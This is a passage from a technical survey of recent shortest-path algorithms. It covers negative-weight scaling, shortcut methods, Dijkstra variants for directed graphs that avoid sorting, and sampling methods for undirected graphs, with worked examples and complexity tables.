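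These prices are the distances from b, and distances always work as prices. The distance to v is at most the distance to u plus w(u, v), so the new weight of the edge is non-negative. If no vertex reaches all the others, we can add an extra vertex with an edge of weight 0 to every vertex and use the distances from there. So suitable prices exist whenever the graph has no negative cycle, meaning a cycle whose weights sum to less than zero. If it has one, no prices work, because they don't change the cycle's total weight.

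The difficulty is that finding these distances is the original problem. Faster algorithms for integer weights therefore approach the right prices in stages.

### Halving the most negative weight

This technique, called scaling, goes back to Harold Gabow's work in 1985. By 1995 Andrew Goldberg had used it to reach a running time of O(m√n log W), where no weight is below −W. Bernstein and colleagues kept Goldberg's outer loop and found a much faster way to carry out each stage.

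A stage starts with weights of at least −2B and finds prices that make every weight at least −B. It adds B to every negative weight, finds prices that make the shifted graph non-negative, and applies the same prices to the unshifted weights. Removing the shift lowers each weight by at most B, so no weight ends below −B.

With integer weights, the algorithm can stop after a fixed number of stages. Suppose no weight is below −1. The algorithm first multiplies every weight by 2n, so any two paths with different lengths differ by at least 2n. On a graph with 250,000 vertices, the most negative weight becomes −500,000, and 19 halvings bring it to no lower than −1. Adding 1 to every weight then removes the remaining negative weights. This lengthens each path by less than n, too little to reverse the order of two paths that differ by 2n, so Dijkstra's algorithm finds the exact shortest paths.

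Each stage still has to find prices for its shifted graph. It can use a hybrid of Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford, which alternates between running Dijkstra's algorithm over the non-negative edges and relaxing each negative edge once. If the shortest path to a vertex contains k negative edges, the vertex's distance estimate is correct after k + 1 rounds. The hybrid is fast when shortest paths contain few negative edges, but in the worst case they contain almost n.

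### Low-diameter decomposition

Bernstein and colleagues make the number of negative edges small by cutting the graph into compact pieces. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of vertices that can all reach one another. A low-diameter decomposition takes a directed graph with non-negative weights and a distance D, and removes a few edges so that any two vertices in the same remaining component are within distance D of each other, in both directions. (The path between them may use removed edges.) The choice of edges is random, and the probability of removing an edge e is

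O(w(e) · log² n / D + n^(−10))

The second term is negligible, so a path of length L loses about (L/D) · log² n edges on average, up to a constant factor, regardless of how many edges it has.

The algorithm finds these edges by growing balls. It picks a vertex as the centre and sets a random radius by flipping a coin that lands heads with probability 80 log n / D. Each tail increases the radius by 1, and the first head stops the growth. The ball contains every vertex that the centre can reach within that radius. The algorithm removes all edges that leave the ball, so no component can cross its boundary, and then recurses inside the ball and continues with the rest of the graph. For some vertices it uses a reverse ball, which contains the vertices that can reach the centre within the radius, and removes the edges that enter it.

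A ball cuts an edge of length w only if its growth stops along that edge, which happens with probability roughly 80·w·log n / D. Each ball contains at most 70% of the current vertices, so a vertex passes through O(log n) levels of recursion, which gives the second logarithm in the formula.

Eventually, each remaining vertex can reach more than half of the vertices within distance D/4, and more than half can reach it within that distance. For any two remaining vertices x and y, the set that x reaches and the set that reaches y must overlap, so the distance from x to y is at most D/2 and the vertices can stay together.

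### The phases of a stage

A stage keeps a limit Δ on the number of negative edges that a shortest path from the extra vertex can contain in the shifted graph. Δ starts at n, and the procedure calls itself with Δ halved until Δ reaches 2, where the hybrid algorithm can finish directly.

For larger Δ, the algorithm runs the decomposition with D = ΔB/2, treating negative weights as 0. It then discards the edges between components and calls itself on the remaining graph with the limit Δ/2.

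The smaller limit is valid because of the shift. Let B = 8 and Δ = 8, so that D = 32, and suppose a shortest path from u to v inside one component had five negative edges. Its shifted length would be at most 0, because the extra vertex also has a direct edge of weight 0 to v. Each of the five edges weighs 8 less in the unshifted graph, so the path's length there would be at most −40. Some path from v back to u has length at most 32, so the two together would form a closed walk of length at most −8. If the graph has no negative cycle, the path can therefore have at most four negative edges, which is Δ/2.

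The recursive call returns prices that make every edge inside a component non-negative. The surviving edges between components form no cycle, so the algorithm can go through the components in an order where these edges all point forward. For each component, it adds the same number to the price of every vertex, low enough to make every surviving edge into the component non-negative. The weights inside the component don't change, because the added number cancels.

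Now only the edges that the decomposition removed can be negative, and the hybrid algorithm handles them in time that depends on how many lie on a shortest path. Such a path has a shifted length of at most 0 and contains at most Δ negative edges of at least −B each, so its positive weights add up to at most ΔB = 2D. The decomposition counts negative weights as 0, so it removes O(log² n) of the path's edges on average. Changing prices doesn't change which paths are shortest, so only these edges can still be negative on the path, however many were negative at first.

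The last phase takes O(m log³ n) expected time. With O(log n) levels of recursion and O(log n) stages, the total is O(m log⁵ n) for weights of at least −1, provided there is no negative cycle. If there is one, this version never stops. Handling negative cycles and weights below −1, and meeting the time bound with high probability, adds a factor of log³ n log W, for a final bound of O(m log⁸ n log W). The output is always correct, because the randomness affects only the running time.

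### Reducing the logarithms

Aaron Bernstein remarked in a talk that about five logarithmic factors seemed inherent to this framework. Bringmann and colleagues quote the remark and give an algorithm with slightly more than three, which runs in O((m + n log log n) log² n log(nW)) time.

Some of the savings came from easy changes, such as using a faster priority queue for integers. A larger one came from replacing the low-diameter decomposition. Each remaining component now has either at most three quarters of the vertices or half the previous limit on negative edges. Either outcome shortens the recursion, and the new decomposition removes only O(log n) edges from a shortest path on average, instead of O(log² n).

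Finding a negative cycle took Bringmann and colleagues the most work. Their algorithm searches for the smallest number M such that adding M to every weight leaves no negative cycle, using a form of binary search that tolerates occasional wrong answers from its test. This addition raises the average edge weight of each cycle by M, so the search is closely related to the minimum cycle mean problem, the problem of finding the lowest average edge weight of any cycle. They solve that problem in the same time.

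In 2025, Li, Mowry and Rao replaced another log n with log log n, giving a running time of O((m + n log log n) log n log log n log(nW)). Their algorithm can spend more time per vertex on smaller pieces of the graph because these pieces need fewer further levels of recursion.

All these algorithms use randomness to cut the graph. *Size-Sensitive Padded Decompositions for Faster Deterministic Negative-Weight Shortest Paths* (Duong, 2026) instead covers the graph with overlapping pieces. A path has to cross the whole overlap to get from the part that belongs only to one piece to the part that belongs only to another, so a path of limited length can change pieces only a limited number of times. But the vertices in the overlaps appear more than once. Following Li, Mowry and Rao, Duong lets small pieces duplicate a larger share of their vertices. The resulting deterministic algorithm runs in O((m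 + n log log n) log² n log(nW)) time, which matches the 2023 randomized bound and is slower than the 2025 one by a factor of log n / log log n.

The table lists the number of steps per edge that each formula gives for graphs with four edges per vertex and no weight below −1, ignoring constants and counting log W as 1.

| Bound | 250,000 vertices | 250 million vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 250,000 | 250 million |
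| Goldberg, 1995 | 500 | 16,000 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2022 | 10.7 billion | 367 billion |
| Bringmann and colleagues, 2023, and Duong, 2026 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Li, Mowry and Rao, 2025 | 2,700 | 8,200 |

By these formulas, Goldberg's algorithm is faster than the best near-linear one up to about 40 million vertices. Large weights favor the newer algorithms, because log W multiplies Goldberg's whole bound but is only added to log n in theirs. With weights down to about minus one million, the crossover comes below 50,000 vertices. The hidden constants could make these sizes much larger or smaller. Bringmann and colleagues did not consider the 2022 version a practical candidate, but hoped that their own would lead to a fast implementation.

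### Real weights

Scaling can stop because integer path lengths are either equal or at least 1 apart. Real path lengths can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed number of halvings is enough. For example, √2 and 1.41421356 differ by about two billionths. An algorithm for arbitrary real weights needs a running time that depends only on n and m. Bellman–Ford's O(mn) bound for such weights stood from the 1950s until Jeremy Fineman's *Single-Source Shortest Paths with Negative Real Weights in Õ(mn^(8/9)) Time* (2023). The gain is small at realistic sizes, since n^(1/9) is only about 4 at 250,000 vertices, but the paper showed that O(mn) could be beaten. *Faster single-source shortest paths with negative real weights via proper hop distance* (Huang, Jin and Quanrud, 2024) lowered the bound to Õ(mn^(4/5)), and further improvements followed.

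A hop is a negative edge on a path. The hybrid algorithm finds the shortest paths with at most h hops in O(h(m + n log n)) time, so researchers try to change the graph until a few hops are enough. All the algorithms that beat Bellman–Ford start by lowering betweenness. A negative edge out of r lies between vertices s and t if we can travel from s to r without negative edges, and then from r to t using at most one, for a total length below 0. The betweenness of s and t is the number of negative edges that lie between them.

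To reduce the number of negative edges that lie between any pair of vertices, the algorithm randomly samples one in every b negative edges and computes prices under which no sampled edge lies between any pair. Computing these prices is itself a shortest-path problem, but it has only about 1/b as many negative edges, so the algorithm can solve it recursively. Almost certainly, at most about b log n negative edges then remain between any pair, because a larger set would have included a sampled edge.

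### Shortcuts

Li, Li, Rao and Zhang found a new use for low betweenness in *Shortcutting for Negative-Weight Shortest Path* (2025). They add edges that bypass negative ones. Suppose a path runs u → r → r′ → w, with weights 5, −4 and 3. The algorithm adds a new vertex r*, subtracts a chosen number, here 3, on the way in, and adds it back on the way out. The edge u → r* gets weight 5 − 3 = 2, and the edge r* → w gets weight −4 + 3 + 3 = 2. The detour has length 4, the same as the original path, but no negative edge.

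In general, the algorithm searches backwards from r and forwards through its negative edge. It picks the number so that both searches reach about equally many vertices. It then adds edges to r* from vertices just outside the backward search, and from r* to vertices just outside the forward search. If either search meets another negative edge at its border, the algorithm adds a single edge that replaces both negative edges.

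One round reduces the number of negative edges on a shortest path from h to at most h − ⌊h/3⌋. If a path starts with 250,000 negative edges, at most 2 remain after 30 rounds, and the hybrid algorithm then computes the shortest paths.

The size of the searches determines the running time. Every vertex in r's backward search forms a pair with every vertex in its forward search, and r's negative edge lies between them. Low betweenness limits the number of such pairs, so the searches cannot all be large. Li, Li, Rao and Zhang bounded the combined size of all the searches by about n^1.5. Since each vertex can have up to n edges, their algorithm runs in O(n^2.5 log^4.5 n) time.

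Two papers from February 2026 reduced the running time to n^(2+o(1)): *An n^(2+o(1)) Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths* (Khanna and Song, 2026) and *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2026). Khanna and Song use extra vertices to represent large neighbourhoods compactly, which limits the number of shortcut edges. On a dense graph, where m is close to n², the new running time is almost the time it takes to read the input.

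On sparse graphs, with m below about n^1.306 (11 million edges for 250,000 vertices), an algorithm by Quanrud and Tajkhorshid remained faster. Its bound was roughly mn^0.696 for all but the sparsest graphs. With a constant number of edges per vertex, the best bound was about n^1.7, although the input size is only proportional to n.

### Almost-linear time at every density

*Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (Hair, Li and colleagues, July 2026) closed that gap with a randomized algorithm that takes m^(1+o(1)) time on every graph. The algorithm still uses the shortcuts, and most of the improvement comes from a better analysis of how many edges they add.

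Hair and colleagues first tighten the limit on the searches. They prove that only about ℓ · b log n negative edges can lie between two groups of ℓ vertices each, while adding up the betweenness limits for all ℓ² pairs would allow about ℓ² · b log n. Which edges lie between the groups depends only on the fixed distances and the prices of those 2ℓ vertices, so there are few enough possible outcomes for one random sample to rule out all the bad ones. This reduces the combined size of the searches from about n^1.5 to n^(1+o(1)), and a version that weights vertices by their number of edges limits the new edges to m^(1+o(1)).

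That would still not be enough, because each round could double the number of edges, and 30 doublings multiply it by a billion. But every shortcut edge represents a path that existed one round earlier. Hair and colleagues unfold these paths, round by round, until only edges of the original graph remain. Assigning each new edge to an original one shows that a round adds at most m^(1+o(1)) edges, where m is the size of the original graph, however many rounds came before it.

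The table shows the exponent of n in each running time, ignoring logarithms and o(1) terms.

| Bound for real weights | m ≈ n | m ≈ n^1.5 | m ≈ n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford, 1950s | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fineman, 2023 | 1.89 | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Huang, Jin and Quanrud, 2024 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Li, Li, Rao and Zhang, 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Quanrud and Tajkhorshid, 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Khanna and Song; Li and colleagues, February 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
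| Hair and colleagues, July 2026 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the July proof is correct, the problem can be solved in close to linear time at every graph density. The dense case has two independent proofs, but the sparse case so far rests on one recent preprint. In October 2024, Elmasry (2024), in *Breaking the Bellman-Ford Shortest-Path Bound*, announced an algorithm for the same problem that needed at most 2√n runs of a modified Dijkstra's algorithm, but *A Refutation of Elmasry's Õ(m√n)-Time Algorithm for Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) refuted the claim ten months later.

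The m^(o(1)) factor is also large. The algorithm uses b = 2^√(log n), so the recursion is about √(log n) levels deep, and each call makes O(log n) further calls. That allows up to roughly (log n)^√(log n) subproblems, each about as large as the input. At 250,000 vertices this bound is about 200,000, close to the factor of n in Bellman–Ford's running time. At 250 million vertices it is about 43 million, a sixth of n. As of November 2026, nobody had published a near-linear algorithm for real weights.

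## Directed graphs: computing distances without sorting them

When no edge weight is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm takes the time needed to read the graph plus n log n time to put the vertices in order of distance. This ordering is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose a source s has one edge to each of a million other vertices, and there are no other edges. The distance to each vertex is the weight of its edge, so an algorithm can copy the weights to the output without comparing any of them. Dijkstra's algorithm still sorts the vertices from nearest to farthest, and sorting a million arbitrary numbers takes about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case.

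The star is an easy case because it has only one route to each vertex. Most graphs have several, and an algorithm has to establish that a distance estimate is final before building on it. Dijkstra's algorithm does this by processing vertices in order of distance. Bernhard Haeupler and four colleagues proved in 2024 that a version of it is optimal if the output must include that order, so a faster algorithm has to identify final estimates in some other way.

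In April 2025, Duan and colleagues published an algorithm that computes shortest-path distances in directed graphs without sorting them, two years after four of them published a randomized algorithm for undirected graphs. The new algorithm is deterministic, works in the comparison-addition model with any non-negative real weights, and runs in O(m (log n)^(2/3)) time. This is less than m + n log n only on sparse graphs, where m grows more slowly than n (log n)^(1/3).

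### Shrinking the frontier

A vertex is complete when its estimate equals its true distance. During a run of Dijkstra's algorithm, the shortest path to every incomplete vertex passes through some complete vertex in the frontier. The frontier can also contain incomplete vertices, and the algorithm has no general way to identify them. Only the frontier vertex with the lowest estimate is guaranteed to be complete, so the algorithm has to find the minimum repeatedly, which takes about log n time per search if the frontier is large. In the four-vertex example, the estimates of a and b are both correct after the first step, but the algorithm can confirm only a's.

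The 2025 algorithm shrinks the frontier with a few Bellman–Ford rounds, which don't require the vertices to be in order. It then roughly orders only the vertices that remain.

It works on a bounded version of the problem. The input is a frontier S and an upper bound B, and the task is to complete every vertex that is closer than B and whose shortest path passes through S. These vertices are the targets. The algorithm relaxes edges outward from S for k rounds and ignores any route of length B or more. There are two possible outcomes:

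- The rounds reach more than k times as many vertices as S contains. All of them are targets, so S is already small compared with the work ahead, and the algorithm keeps all of it.
- The rounds reach fewer vertices. Any target whose shortest path has fewer than k edges after its last complete frontier vertex is now complete. Every other target depends on a frontier vertex that has at least k vertices in its shortest-path tree.

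In the second case, the algorithm keeps only the frontier vertices with large trees, which Duan and colleagues call pivots. To find them, it looks at the edges that produced the current estimates. These edges form a forest, and a pivot is a frontier vertex at the root of a tree with at least k vertices. The trees don't overlap, so at most one in k of the reached vertices is a pivot. (Ties between path lengths could spoil the forest, so the algorithm breaks them by number of edges and then by vertex number.)

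Suppose k is 3, B is 30, and the frontier consists of p, q and r, with correct estimates 10, 11 and 12. A chain of four edges of weight 1 leads from p to p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. Edges of weight 5 and 6 lead to a vertex x from q and r respectively. Three rounds complete p₁, p₂ and p₃ and set x to 16, through q. The trees of p, q and r now have four, two and one vertices, so only p is a pivot. The algorithm can drop q and r because every vertex that depended on them is complete. The only incomplete vertex, p₄, depends on p.

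Each round follows the edges out of the vertices it has just reached, so finding pivots takes about k steps per reached vertex if no vertex has many edges. Duan and colleagues ensure this by first replacing every vertex with a ring of copies, one per neighbour, joined by edges of weight 0. Distances stay the same, and no copy has more than two edges in or two edges out. The four-vertex example, which has 5 edges, grows to 10 vertices and 15 edges. In general the new graph has O(m) vertices and edges, which is still O(n) on a sparse graph.

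### A partially sorted queue

The pivots go into a data structure that replaces Dijkstra's heap. It returns the M vertices with the lowest estimates as an unsorted batch, rather than one vertex at a time, together with a value that separates their estimates from the rest.

The data structure stores its entries in blocks of at most M. The blocks are in order, but the entries inside a block are not. To insert a vertex, the structure finds the right block with about log(N/M) comparisons, where N is the number of entries, and adds the vertex to that block's list. When a block grows past M entries, the structure finds the median in linear time and splits the block there. Removing a batch takes constant time per vertex, because the structure only has to look through the first few blocks.

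This saves time only if M is large, but the vertices within a large batch are still unsorted. So the algorithm solves a smaller bounded problem for each batch, with a smaller M, and repeats this until each batch contains a single vertex.

### The recursion

A second parameter, t, sets the batch sizes. A call at level l receives a frontier of at most 2^(lt) vertices and passes batches of at most 2^((l−1)t) vertices to level l − 1. The run starts at level (log n)/t, rounded up, with s as the only frontier vertex and an infinite bound. Each call above level 0 does the following:

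1. Run k rounds of relaxation to find the pivots, and insert them into a new queue.
2. Remove a batch with the lowest estimates, along with the separating value Bᵢ.
3. Call the next level down with this batch as its frontier and Bᵢ as its bound. It returns a set of complete vertices.
4. Relax the edges out of those vertices, insert the vertices whose estimates these edges set, and return to step 2.

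At level 0 the frontier is a single complete vertex, and a short run of Dijkstra's algorithm finds the nearest k + 1 vertices that depend on it.

Step 3 is safe even though the batch is unsorted and may contain incomplete vertices. Any incomplete vertex whose distance is below Bᵢ has a shortest path that passes through some complete vertex in the queue. That complete vertex is at least as close, so its estimate is also below Bᵢ, and the batch includes it. The smaller problem therefore has a valid frontier.

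A small batch may still have an enormous number of targets. If a call had to finish them all, its queue could grow until insertions became as slow as in a heap. A call therefore stops once it has completed about k·2^(lt) vertices. It returns a new bound, smaller than the one it received, and all its targets below the new bound are complete. The caller puts the unfinished part of the batch back at the front of its queue. This takes little time, since a call that stops early has completed at least k vertices for each vertex in the batch.

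### Where log^(2/3) n comes from

Calls at the same level complete separate sets of vertices, so each level handles at most n vertices in total, and there are (log n)/t levels. On the constant-degree graph, three costs dominate:

- Finding pivots takes k steps per vertex on every level, or n·k·(log n)/t in total.
- Each level inserts at most n/k pivots at a cost of about t each. Over all levels this takes n·(log n)/k.
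- Relaxed edges also cause insertions at a cost of about t, but each edge does so only once in the whole run. These insertions take mt.

Without pivots, a vertex could go through a queue on each of the (log n)/t levels, taking time t per level. That would add up to log n time per vertex, the same as a full sort.

The algorithm relaxes an edge on several levels of the recursion, so the time spent on edges needs some explanation. Suppose three nested calls have bounds 5, 20 and 100, and all three complete a vertex u at distance 4. An edge of weight 10 from u to v gives v an estimate of 14. The innermost call ignores v because 14 is above its bound. The middle call inserts v into its queue in the ordinary way. For the outermost call, 14 is below the bound of 20 that it gave to the middle call. If v is still incomplete when the middle call returns, the outermost call puts it with the other leftovers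 and inserts them as a group at the front of its queue, which takes only about log k time per vertex. These group insertions take O(m log^(1/3) n · log log n) time in total, which is less than the main terms.

With m proportional to n, the time per vertex is therefore about k(log n)/t + (log n)/k + t. Setting k = log^(1/3) n and t = log^(2/3) n makes all three terms equal to log^(2/3) n. No other choice does better within this scheme. If every term is at most T, then t is at most T, so the first term, from the pivot search, requires k to be at most T²/log n. The second term, from the pivot insertions, requires k to be at least (log n)/T. Together these give T³ ≥ log² n, so T is at least log^(2/3) n.

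The parameters come out as whole numbers for n = 2^27, about 134 million vertices. Here log n is 27, k is 3, t is 9, and there are three levels above the base case. A full-sized frontier splits into up to 2⁹ = 512 batches on each level:

| Level | Largest frontier | Largest batch passed down | Call stops after completing about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 134,217,728 (starts with s alone) | 262,144 | 402,653,184, so never |
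| 2 | 262,144 | 512 | 786,432 |
| 1 | 512 | 1 | 1,536 |
| 0 | 1 | – | 3 |

An insertion now has to find one of roughly 1,500 blocks, which takes about 11 comparisons. A heap holding all 134 million vertices could need 27. If every hidden constant were 1, finding pivots would take 9 steps per vertex (three rounds on three levels), inserting them would take another 9, and each edge would take 9. With as many edges as vertices, the total is 27 steps per vertex, compared with 28 for Dijkstra's algorithm. The bound is smaller than n log n by a factor of log^(1/3) n, which is 3 at this size, so adding three equal terms cancels the gain.

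### Cheaper pivots

Using a larger k would reduce the number of insertions, but each additional round of relaxation adds a step per vertex on every level. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, reduced the time needed to find pivots from k to about log k per vertex. The extra rounds had seemed unavoidable because the 2025 algorithm needs to know which frontier vertex each target depends on. The February 2026 algorithm works without this information by grouping frontier vertices that are close together in the graph and tracking one from each group.

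To form the groups, it runs a short Dijkstra search from each frontier vertex. A search ends in one of three ways:

- It finds k vertices, and the algorithm records them as a new tree.
- It runs into an earlier tree, and the algorithm joins the two.
- It runs out of vertices below the bound before it finds k. If the starting vertex was complete, every target that depends on it now is too. If not, its own shortest path passes through another complete frontier vertex, which can take its place. The algorithm sets the starting vertex aside until some other edge lowers its estimate.

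The algorithm then cuts the trees into edge-disjoint pieces of k to 3k vertices each, and the frontier vertices in a piece form a group. Only the vertex with the lowest estimate in each group goes into the queue. Duan and colleagues call this vertex a pivot too, although it now represents the others in its group and the algorithm does not discard them.

For example, a group might have three members with estimates 5, 8 and 40. The algorithm inserts only the first into the queue. When a batch with separating value 10 includes that member, the algorithm scans the group and adds the member with estimate 8. If the call completes both, the member with estimate 40 becomes the new pivot and goes into the queue. A scan takes at most about k steps, because groups are small.

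Replacing a pivot requires an insertion, and a group may need many replacements, but the number of tree edges limits the total. If a group loses its pivot in ten different calls, the ten old pivots lie in one tree but different calls completed them, so that tree has at least nine edges whose two ends belong to different calls. No deeper call contains both ends of such an edge, and the trees share no edges, so each edge accounts for at most one replacement in the whole run. Apart from one replacement per group, replacements therefore add only O(mt) time.

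A call that stops early may also lower the estimate of a group member without completing it. The pivot may then no longer have the lowest estimate in its group, and checking would take too long. Duan and colleagues prove that this is harmless because the shortest path to any such member passes through a complete vertex already in the queue, so the algorithm no longer has to track that member through its group.

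The algorithm sets k to t/log t, which reduces the time for inserting pivots to log t per vertex on every level, the same as for the searches. When m is proportional to n, the total time per vertex is about (log t)(log n)/t + t. The two terms balance when t is about √(log n · log log n), which gives a running time of O(n√(log n · log log n)).

On denser graphs the algorithm is faster if it splits vertices less. If each copy may have up to δ edges, the transformed graph has O(m/δ) vertices. Search time grows with the number of vertices and insertion time with the number of edges, so a larger δ reduces the search time. The best δ is proportional to the average number of edges per vertex, up to a maximum of about log log n. This gives the general bound of O(m√(log n) + √(mn log n log log n)), where the first term is larger once m reaches n log log n. The algorithm is deterministic and uses the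 same model as before. It improves on Dijkstra's algorithm when m grows more slowly than n√(log n), a wider range than in 2025. Duan and colleagues published it at ICALP 2026, a theory conference.

### Faster local searches

The log log n factor in the February bound comes from the short Dijkstra searches, each of which sorts about k vertices. If a search takes g steps per vertex it reaches, the whole algorithm takes about n√(g log n) time on a sparse graph. In the February version, g is about log log n. Two preprints from November 2026 reduce g by also using the recursive method for the short searches.

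*Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) reduces g to about √(log log n), so the running time for m = O(n) becomes O(n√(log n) · (log log n)^(1/4)). Inside each local search, the algorithm runs the bounded recursion from a single vertex, and this recursion needs even smaller searches to form its own groups. If those searches used heaps, the bound would have an extra factor of (log log log n)^(1/4). That weaker bound appears in B1, a public draft from which Grishin and Zabokritskiy adapted their recursion and which they describe as unverified.

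They remove the extra factor by sorting all the short routes out of each vertex once, before the search begins. In the four-vertex example, the routes of at most two edges out of s, from shortest to longest, are:

| Rank | Route | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s → a | 2 |
| 1 | s → b | 3 |
| 2 | s → b → a | 4 |
| 3 | s → b → t | 5 |
| 4 | s → a → t | 6 |

The algorithm stores the pending routes as the bits of one integer, with one bit per rank. A search from s starts with bits 0 and 1 set. The lowest set bit is 0, so a gets distance 2. The algorithm then clears every bit whose route ends at a and sets bit 4, for the route that continues from a to t. The lowest set bit is now 1, so b gets distance 3 and the algorithm sets bit 3. It leaves bit 2 clear because that route ends at a, which already has its distance. Bit 3 is next, so t gets distance 5. Clearing the routes that end at t leaves no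 bits set, so the search ends.

With precomputed tables, each of these steps takes a constant number of lookups, however many bits change. The order also stays valid if the search starts from a different estimate at s, because this adds the same amount to every length. The number of routes grows quickly with their length, so Grishin and Zabokritskiy use this technique only for the smallest searches. The integers represent ranks, not weights, and the algorithm still only adds and compares the weights.

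The improvement covers a narrow range of densities. With d edges per vertex, the bound is lower than the February one when d stays constant. If d grows with n, the bound is lower only as long as d log d grows more slowly than log log n. At d = log log n it is already higher. The table gives the cost per vertex at different densities, with λ for log log n and constants omitted:

| Number of edges | Dijkstra | April 2025 | February 2026 | Grishin and Zabokritskiy |
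|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | log n | log^(2/3) n | √(log n) · λ^(1/2) | √(log n) · λ^(1/4) |
| n√λ | log n | log^(2/3) n · λ^(1/2) | √(log n) · λ^(3/4) | √(log n) · λ^(5/8) |
| nλ | log n | log^(2/3) n · λ | √(log n) · λ | no improvement |
| n√(log n) | log n | log^(7/6) n | log n | no improvement |
| n log n | log n | log^(5/3) n | log^(3/2) n | no improvement |

In the last row, Dijkstra's algorithm already takes linear time, since m is then n log n.

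For n = 2^27, the formulas in the first row give 27, 9, 11.3 and 7.7. The February value is higher than the 2025 one until n reaches about 2^980. The newest improvements change these values little at any realistic size. The values don't measure speed, since the constants are unknown, and the November algorithm switches to Dijkstra's algorithm on any graph that a computer could store.

### Bounds that depend on the graph

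*Faster Directed SSSP on Digraphs with Random Sparse Supports* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) removes the remaining factor of (log log n)^(1/4) for some graphs. The algorithm groups the frontier with a depth-first search, which ignores edge weights and takes constant time per vertex. The search can get stuck in a small region with too few vertices to justify the time a group takes. The algorithm then either drops a frontier vertex or finds a short cycle in the region and records it, so that the cycle does not cause the problem again.

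This works well if short cycles are rare. If no two cycles with fewer than about √(log n) vertices share a vertex, ignoring edge directions, the algorithm takes O(n√(log n)) time for m = O(n). A random graph with a fixed average number of edges per vertex has this property with probability close to 1, and the time bound then holds even if an adversary chooses the directions, the weights and the source. On other sparse graphs the algorithm can take O(n log n) time. Alternating between its steps and those of the general algorithm gives the better of the two bounds, up to a factor of 2.

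Cai (2026), in *Uniform Guarded Bootstrapping for Topology-Sensitive Directed Shortest Paths*, starts with the star. For a fixed graph and source, let K be the smallest number of additions and comparisons that is enough to compute the distances, whatever the weights. The program that achieves K may be designed for that one graph. On a star, K is 0. In the four-vertex example, K is at most 5, because the distance to a takes one addition and one comparison, and the distance to t takes two additions and one comparison.

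Cai's algorithm works on any graph, does not need K in advance, and takes O(m + n + K·Φ(K)·e^(O(log* K))) time. The term log* K is the number of times one must take the logarithm of K to reach 1, which is at most 5 for any K of realistic size. Φ(K) is roughly √(log K) · (log log K)^(1/4) · (log log log K)^(1/8) · …, with the exponent halving each time.

This pattern comes from repeatedly replacing the local searches. Generation 0 has the same logarithmic factor as the February algorithm. Each later generation uses the previous one for its local searches, which splits the last exponent between two logarithms. Each generation may multiply the constant by a fixed amount, so the algorithm uses only about log* K generations.

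A local search usually stops early, when it has found enough vertices, but the previous generation's time bound covers only complete runs. Cai compares a stopped search with a complete run on a small graph made up of the vertices the stopped search has accepted and their neighbours. The two runs take identical steps up to the stopping point, so the stopped search takes no longer than the complete run.

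Before any of this, the algorithm removes every edge from u to v where all routes from s to u already pass through v, because no shortest route needs such an edge. If the only edges left start at s, as in the star, the algorithm reads the distances off them and takes linear time. Otherwise, it solves a smaller problem whose size is at most proportional to K.

For m = O(n), the bound is O(n√(log n) · (log log n)^(1/4+o(1))), slightly above that of Grishin and Zabokritskiy. On a dense graph where most edges can matter, K is at least about m/2, so the bound exceeds m√(log n) and is worse than that of Dijkstra's algorithm. Cai's manuscript is dated 3 November 2026, and Grishin and Zabokritskiy's first paper appeared on 19 November. The two constructions differ, but both depend on a new analysis of searches that stop early. As of November 2026, all three were preprints.

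## Undirected graphs: samples, hierarchies and the approach to linear time

Any shortest-path algorithm for directed graphs also works on undirected ones, because an undirected edge is equivalent to two opposite directed edges of the same weight. But undirected edges constrain distances more. Suppose u is at distance 100 from the source and an edge of weight 3 joins u to v. If the edge runs only from u to v, then v is at distance at most 103, but another route could put it at distance 1. If the edge is undirected, v must also be at distance at least 97, because otherwise the route to u through v would be shorter than 100. Vertices that are close together therefore have nearly equal distances from the source, and an algorithm can handle them as a group.

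### Sampling the queue

In *A Randomized Algorithm for Single-Source Shortest Path on Undirected Real-Weighted Graphs*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2023) gave the first algorithm to beat O(m + n log n) on sparse graphs with arbitrary non-negative real weights. The algorithm keeps Dijkstra's heap small by putting only a random sample of the vertices in it.

It first splits vertices, as the directed algorithms do, so that none has more than three neighbours. It then samples each vertex with probability 1/k and adds the source to the sample. Every other vertex joins the bundle of its nearest sampled vertex. The ball of a vertex v contains every vertex closer to v than v's nearest sampled vertex. A search outward from v reaches a sampled vertex after k vertices on average, so the average ball has at most k vertices.

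When a sampled vertex u leaves the heap, the algorithm finds the exact distance of every vertex v in its bundle. It tries the route through u, the routes through vertices in v's ball, and the routes that enter the ball by one edge from outside. It then relaxes the edges from the bundle to each neighbour y and continues from y to every vertex in y's ball. Whenever an unsampled vertex's distance estimate falls, the algorithm also updates the estimate of its nearest sampled vertex.

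For example, let the path s – x – y – c – d – v have edge weights 2, 4, 1, 3 and 1, so that v is at distance 11 from s. The sampled vertices are s, q and u. Three other edges join q to y with weight 4, u to v with weight 3, and u to s with weight 9.

| Vertex | Distance from s | Nearest sampled vertex | Others in its ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | s, at 2 | none |
| y | 6 | q, at 4 | c |
| c | 7 | q, at 5 | y, d, v |
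| d | 10 | u, at 4 | c, v |
| v | 11 | u, at 3 | d |

The source s leaves the heap first. Its bundle contains x, at distance 2. From x the algorithm sets y to 6, c to 7 (because c is in y's ball) and q to 10. The direct edge from s sets u to 9, so u leaves the heap next. The route to v through u has length 12. But d is in v's ball and c is a neighbour of d, so the algorithm also tries 7 + 3 + 1 = 11, which is correct. Then q leaves the heap, which confirms the distances of y and c. The algorithm has finished v, at distance 11, before y, at distance 6, so it hasn't sorted the vertices by distance.

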